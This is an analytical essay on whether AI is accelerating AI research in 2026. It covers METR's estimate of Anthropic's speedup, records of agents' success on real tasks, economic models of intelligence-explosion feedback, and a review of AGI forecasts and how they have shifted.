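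Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where research is heading. The card is more relevant to how much AI speeds up research today. The prospectus contains a forecast by people with unusually good information, at a company that would have faced legal risk for misleading investors.

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. On 30 November, Amodei published a second part of his essay on slowing down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article by Tech Trenches, reports his view that AI systems cannot yet create their own successors but could soon. Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic can verify the original date or the delay.

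### OpenAI's and Google's records of real work

Naam's main evidence against a rapid speedup comes from tasks that researchers gave AI agents as part of their work. OpenAI published success rates by task length for January to July 2026, then added more months and revised its method in November. Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam uses these data for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes at Google and now about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

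He compares these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on Epoch AI's index. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the benchmarks are badly misleading about real research.

Much of the gap comes from differences in whose speed is used to measure tasks, as Naam partly acknowledges. METR times generally skilled people, and an expert who knows the code may finish the same task up to ten times as fast. If researchers at OpenAI and Google measure tasks by their own speed, and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to factors of about three and four.

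Agents' success rate also falls very slowly as tasks get longer, so a small difference in reliability produces a large difference in the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Together with Naam's figure of 16 minutes at 80% success, this implies that the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length, much as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. At that rate, a threefold gap in length corresponds to the difference between 80% and 89% success on tasks of the same length. Real work is harder for agents than benchmarks are, but "33 times" overstates the difference.

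His point about growth is harder to dismiss. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This may be because researchers give better agents harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improved. OpenAI could test this by running each new model on a fixed sample of June's tasks. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

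None of these figures measures how fast models improve. OpenAI's success rates measure what an agent can finish. A company could double its pace even with agents that fail often, if people can catch the failures with little effort.

OpenAI also assesses its models for their potential to speed up AI development. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, treats AI self-improvement as one of three tracked risks, along with biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. It includes evaluations for deciding whether a model's self-improvement capabilities are "High". In the 2025 edition of the policy that defines these levels, High meant an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, could mean producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in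 2024. High is therefore defined by how much a model helps researchers, and a model could reach it without speeding up the company's progress much.

### Agents left to do the research alone

The NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites tested AI agents working without people's help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the questions behind two papers. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not have read the answers. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

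The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers because of the poor research judgement that Salvaggio describes, not because of engineering problems. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, so the weakness was not limited to one company's model.

Human reviewers also reject many papers written by people, and two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. But the pattern matches what METR heard at Anthropic. Agents that can build almost anything a researcher asks for will save her a lot of time, but they will waste six days if she leaves them working on a bad idea.

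### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure directly how AI affects developers' speed. It recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

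This result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they also knew their own code better than most programmers do. But it is still a good reason to distrust the Slack polls. If people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all, an average answer of 12 is weak evidence of how much it helps.

In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both results were also consistent with a small slowdown. METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others didn't submit the tasks they most wanted AI for. Their reluctance made the speedup hard to measure with this kind of trial, but it is also some evidence that AI is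 useful to them.

### Why unreliable agents can still save time

The findings about Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI's 16 minutes, the two rejected papers and the slower developers of 2025 can all be accurate, because they measure different ways of using AI. An important link between them is the effort needed to check the AI's work.

Suppose a researcher would need *t* minutes to do a task by hand, and an agent succeeds with probability *p*. She spends *o* minutes writing the request and checking the result, works on something else while the agent runs, and does the task herself if it fails. Her expected time is

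*o* + (1 − *p*)*t*

so she saves time whenever *o* is less than *pt*.

| By hand | Agent's success rate | Request and checking | Expected time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 times as fast |
| 150 minutes | 50% | 10 minutes | 85 minutes | 1.8 times as fast |
| 150 minutes | 50% | 90 minutes | 165 minutes | Slower |

The agent is more useful on the longer task, even though it fails half the time, because each success saves more than two hours. Naam's 80% standard is therefore better for judging whether agents can be left unsupervised than for judging how much they help. If checking takes 90 minutes, using the same agent wastes time, which may be what happened to experts reviewing unfamiliar code in 2025. In open-ended research, a researcher may not discover until much later that the agent has failed, so the total time spent finding failures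 can exceed the time the agent saves.

Anthropic's researchers have advantages over the people in these other studies. They use stronger models than those available to the public, they can run many agents at once, and much of their work can be checked quickly with a test score. So a doubled pace at Anthropic would not imply that other laboratories or other sciences had sped up as much.

### Taking the newest model away

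METR interprets the findings from Anthropic's year to mean that AI has multiplied the company's progress by roughly 1.7. They could also mean that catching up and higher spending explain most of the change, and that AI mainly produces more code. Another year of index scores wouldn't do much to show which explanation is right, because AI use and spending will probably both rise.

An AI company could test these explanations with an experiment. For three months, it would limit a randomly chosen half of its research teams to a model from a year earlier, while the rest used the newest one. Both groups would get the same chips. The company would decide in advance which outcomes to measure, such as how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Outside experts would also judge the teams' ideas without knowing which model had helped. If METR is right,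 the teams with the newest model should achieve well over 50% more than the others. If spending and catching up explain the year's progress, the two groups should achieve similar results.

Such a trial would be expensive, and researchers would resist it, as METR's developers did. Teams would also share ideas, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. But Anthropic has already agreed to something similar on a small scale. Tech Trenches reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Two weeks is too short to measure progress reliably, and there is no comparison group because the restriction applies to every team. If Anthropic instead gave each new model to a random half of its teams immediately and to the other half after three months, it could estimate the effect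 of AI on its own research with every release.

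## Whether faster AI research would keep accelerating

Even if METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason, the pace could settle at the new level, fall back or keep rising. The outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Economists have a standard model of this, and most published estimates use some version of it.

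### A model of the feedback

Let *A* be the quality of a company's software, measured by efficiency. When *A* doubles, the company can run the same AI researcher on half as many chips. Let *E* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much growth increases with effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so λ is usually lower. At 0.6, doubling the effort gives about 1.5 times the growth. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as good, the same effort improves it half as fast.

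While people do the research, effort grows only if the company hires more of them. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

c · A^(λ − β)

If λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as the software improves. If it is below 1, growth slows down because the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the extra researchers. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

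With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, because 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each takes about 15% more, because 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the later ones take:

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (λ/β = 1.2) | β = 0.8 (λ/β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| 6th | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 11th | 6 months | 48 months |
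| Total for the first ten | 7.5 years | 20 years |

A ratio above 1 need not mean a sudden explosion. In the accelerating case, progress becomes twice as fast only after ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, though these numbers are only illustrative.

Taken literally, the formula also gives infinitely good software after about 15 years in the accelerating case. Real limits would stop the acceleration long before then. For example, code that already runs a chip at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, adds that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of models takes at least a few weeks to train, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't become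 infinite on any date.

### Diminishing returns in chips and software

Researchers can estimate λ/β from history. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *E*

with both rates measured in doublings per year. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that effort doubles once, λ/β is 2.

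The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows only that β is above zero, not that λ/β is below 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, which gives a ratio of about 5. Denser chips did not add chip designers, so progress in chip design did not accelerate explosively.

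For software, the estimates are much closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues on chess, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden on computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on vision and language models.

| Field | Estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
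| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Even for language models, the result depends on the measure of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that efficiency has improved 3-fold a year in pretraining, and 3.5-fold or 10-fold when later training and other methods are included. If research effort triples each year, those figures give ratios of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Effort is also uncertain, because available figures for AI companies usually count all employees, including those who do no research.

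### Researchers and chips

The simple model assumes that research needs only researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If AI supplies many new researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

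How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can increase its research output without limit by adding researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and output approaches a ceiling set by the chips. The table shows an example in which researchers and chips start out equally important and only the number of researchers grows.

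| Researchers | Research output, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers are highly substitutable.

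But the companies' models also grew, and testing an idea at close to full size required more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counted near-full-size experiments instead of computing power. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on people. The companies didn't seem able to replace experiments with researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

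Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The second makes more sense if ideas have to be tested at nearly full scale, but its data are worse. They assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed a lot over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

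If σ is below 1, software alone can produce self-sustaining acceleration only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers would produce accelerating progress even without AI. If σ is above 1, the original condition applies, which is that λ/β exceeds 1.

At exactly 1, the condition becomes stricter because λ is multiplied by the researchers' share of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a share of about 70%, based on labour costs in research and development generally, so λ/β would have to exceed 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With that share, λ/β would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any central estimate in the table above.

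### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates of the feedback's strength start from different assumptions about how much of the research AI does:

| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI has fully automated AI research | λ/β between 1 and 4 |
| Tadepalli | Automation continues at its recent pace and experiments are not a constraint | Acceleration in 49% of simulations |
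| Cunningham and colleagues | AI helps as much as staff at Anthropic reported | A bit over half the strength needed |
| Naam | Returns diminish at every step | A fifth to a tenth of the strength needed |
| Garicano and Imas | Past spending shows how costly progress is | Explosion less likely |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much AI has helped so far. Both findings could be true, since a feedback loop that is too weak while people do much of the work might become strong enough once AI takes over that work.

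Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software has to become roughly 15% more efficient to gain one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). They also put λ/β at 1, so research effort would have to rise by about the same 15% per point for acceleration to sustain itself. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, AI's benefit to Anthropic's engineers went from nothing clearly measurable to the fourfold gain they reported in a survey. That is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the required 15%.

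The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Redwood Research argued and Cunningham and colleagues accept. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%, and the loop would need to be about three and a half times as strong. Naam estimates that it must be 5–10 times stronger, which is what this formula would give if AI had multiplied research output by 1.3 to 1.6. Much of the apparent conflict between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

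An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI doubled research output over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of the last four added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising. In a July note for METR, two of them said that the most uncertain link in the model is the one from more capable AI to faster progress in algorithms, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

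Without relying on surveys, Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each chip produces on those tasks. He finds that both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If only output per chip improves, a company has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only the share of tasks grows, the company has to spread its chips over more work.

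He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The automation side of the loop looks well above the threshold, at 3.45 times. Efficiency is at only 1.07 times the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The 49% figure is the share of simulations in which both conditions held, given the ranges Tadepalli chose for uncertain inputs. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion, and he left out shortages of chips for training or experiments. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest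 fifth.

According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each further unit of AI progress has required more research spending. This is good evidence of diminishing returns (β above zero), but everyone in the table already assumes them. To show that the loop is too weak, one would also need evidence that returns diminish faster than automated effort grows.

### Getting more from the same chips

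People who expect an explosion have several replies to the shortage of chips, including that AI could learn more from smaller experiments. If a company can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand tests with the chips needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu accept this but point out that a fixed saving doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It raises the limit on progress once, so AI would have to keep finding ways to make useful experiments smaller.

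Small experiments can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that pretraining efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some methods therefore help a large model much more than a small test would suggest. In the extreme case, better software stops helping until a company gets more chips for training. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for different methods.

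Another reply is that AI could choose experiments better. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If nine out of ten experiments fail, a researcher who could always predict which would succeed would get ten times as many successes from the same chips. After that, further gains would have to come from better ideas.

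There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But the agents in the NeurIPS experiment kept pursuing failed approaches. METR had six models start the speedrun from a highly optimised version, and the models made only small contributions.

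A company could also run many agents in parallel. In the model, the benefit depends on λ. With a thousand times as many agents, research goes 63 times as fast if λ = 0.6, but only four times as fast if λ = 0.2. Naam thinks the models that predict an explosion assume far larger benefits from parallel agents than experiments support. But his evidence is mainly about solving harder problems, and a company could spread its agents over thousands of separate questions, where they would interfere with each other less.

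Extra agents may also run out of work they can do. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can't reach the higher branches. More robots of the same height will clear the lower branches sooner and then stop. Tadepalli similarly objects that the simple model implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. More capable agents would reach higher branches, so this objection applies to adding copies of one model rather than to self-improvement in general. The agents also need chips, which the company then can't use for experiments.

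### When the supply of chips grows

All of these calculations ask what would happen with a fixed number of chips, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself would still amplify that growth. Suppose AI takes over all the research, and the number of chips then grows as fast as human research effort used to. In the simple model, software progress eventually becomes faster than it was before by a factor of

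1 / (1 − λ/β)

Progress would settle at four times its old pace if λ/β were 0.75, and at twice its old pace if λ/β were 0.5. So even if gradualists are right that acceleration won't sustain itself, the world could still see several years' worth of software progress every year for as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

AI might also increase the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Forethought thinks these loops could cause an intelligence explosion even if software improvements alone could not, and that an explosion is very likely eventually if AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. But the two chip loops take longer because they require building factories. A company can already take part in a simpler version of the loop by selling access to better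 models and using the money to buy chips.

### What a doubled pace can tell us

A jump in research effort raises the pace of progress whether λ/β is above or below 1, so METR's result doesn't show the value of the ratio. If AI cut the time a company needs to double its efficiency from 12 months to 6, the next two doublings would take 5.6 and 5.2 months if λ/β were 1.2, or 6.9 and 7.9 months if it were 0.75. With a ratio of 0.75, the company would return to its old pace after about 40 months. But a year after the jump, progress would still be about 1.6 times as fast as before it, compared with about 2.3 times with a ratio of 1.2. METR's interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both.

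The same difficulty arises in more general models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

If the pace had already settled, the 1.7-fold increase from AI, as estimated from METR's figures, would imply a feedback loop at about 40% of the strength needed to keep research accelerating, since 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7. But nobody knows whether the pace has settled. Even if it has, the 40% would depend on both λ/β and how much of the research AI does, so λ/β couldn't be calculated from it alone.

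To estimate λ/β, outsiders would need to know how fast efficiency improves inside AI companies, for both small and large models, and how much the companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any company spends on this. If effort has grown that quickly, estimates of λ/β based on the number of employees will be too high.

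Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also experiment by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling either alone added 10% to progress but doubling both added 50%, researchers and chips would be strong complements, and λ would be about 0.6.

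To measure β, a company could have the same AI agents improve successive versions of its training software, with the same chips and one month for each version. If a later version was four times as efficient as an earlier one and the agents improved it half as fast, β would be about 0.5. The agents would have to be models trained before the company made those improvements, because otherwise they might reproduce its researchers' changes from memory.

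## How earlier forecasts fared and what forecasters say now

Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to determine how much improvements in AI speed up research, so forecasters rely on trends, models and judgement. Their dates for AI that can do most expert work range from 2027 to mid-century.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). The website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had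 published at leading AI conferences. The writer Scott Alexander gives his own dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
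| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
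| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without disruption |

The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their forecast of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The AI Impacts survey is three years old, and the institute's and Metaculus's figures predate METR's November assessment.

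Forecasts differ partly because they define general AI differently. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, although similar numbers of people answered both questions. One question asks about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass tests on a computer, including Winograd schemas, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The other asks about the first general system, which must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics could therefore give an early date for the weakly general system and a late date for the general one.

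But definitions can't explain why the forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts are more than twenty years apart. Their milestones for expert work are fairly similar, and neither requires a robot.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how automated coding could lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think a date after 2027 is much more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and the scenario was faster than roughly 80% of the outcomes the group considered.

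The group has since revised its dates in both directions. Lifland explains his own changes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The later changes come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
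| April 2025 | Lifland: AGI in 2031 | The group's models gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he allowed for errors in them |
| July 2025 | Lifland: AGI in 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed developers down |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3–5 years later than in the old model; Lifland: AGI in 2035 | A new model with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
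| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | METR's time horizons were doubling every 4–4.5 months |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | All authors: superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

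Press coverage made the December revision look larger than it was. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, from 2027 to Kokotajlo's new date of "around 2030". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Lifland's post, the group complained that newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median.

The August method shows how much these dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no benefit, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is today's coding uplift, *U* is the uplift from an automated coder and *d* is the doubling time in months, the wait is

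*d* · log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. But METR's February data suggested an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by about a year. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

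The group has also graded *AI 2027*, and at first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies was at 80% of the predicted level, and uplift was at only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed the prediction. By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, and in November it calculated from METR's estimate that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The uplift figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but such a quick change from 17% to ahead of schedule suggests that at least one of them was badly wrong.

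### Responses to METR's assessment

METR's finding surprised even people who expected fast progress. Its estimates imply that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by at least 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

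Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in research judgement, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own productivity. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date in those simulations was February 2027, and it moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May.

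These dates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. The group published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why its earlier model had been wrong.

Such a large change also needs strong evidence. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. In November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Suppose he would have given that a 15% chance in August. To reach 50%, he would need evidence nearly six times as likely to appear if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. METR's assessment alone may not be that strong, given its wide uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues say it was their biggest single source but not the only one.

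Patel and Christiano also moved their dates forward, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also called for much more and better evidence. One reason for alarm was that METR had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

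Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast because he had expected a result like METR's, and he thinks people making large revisions should have made them months ago. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

Naam did not change his view. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that influential forecasts predict that by 2027 AI will do tasks that take people years, and he wants forecasters to give more weight to the records of real work at OpenAI and Google. Tadepalli accepted most of METR's findings but still did not expect superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%.

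Later in November, after the AI Futures Project's update, OpenAI published research on its own progress. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve. This is a good reason for caution about crediting AI alone with multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7. If it had, we would expect a clear acceleration at a rival with comparable models, unless something else was slowing that rival down. OpenAI's staff do use AI heavily, and many spend tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day on it. The result fits Naam's suggestion that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up.

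### Predictions that were too early or too late

People at AI companies have often been too optimistic. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted AI "smarter than the smartest human" by the following year or within two years. Both dates have passed without such a system. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*, the share even at Anthropic was only a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the later date. Amodei's date was wrong, though AI did soon write most of his company's code, as he had expected.

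OpenAI did better with its "automated research intern". In October 2025 it set a target date of September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded. But the company both defined the milestone and judged the result.

Sceptical predictions have failed too. In 2022, LeCun claimed that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a moving table, and he was proved wrong about a year later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

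Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated AI benchmark scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected models to solve half the problems until 2025.

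Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses examples for 2025, though Epoch thinks the error gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to doubt the experts' median of 2050, but only to the extent that benchmarks measure the abilities in question.

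Karpathy's estimate of about a decade until AGI still stands. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes him complaining of "some over-prediction" in the industry and answering "Actually making it work" when Patel asked what would take ten years.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. He no longer thinks so, but nobody has built such a researcher, so his old prediction is also still open.

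### Learning or following the news

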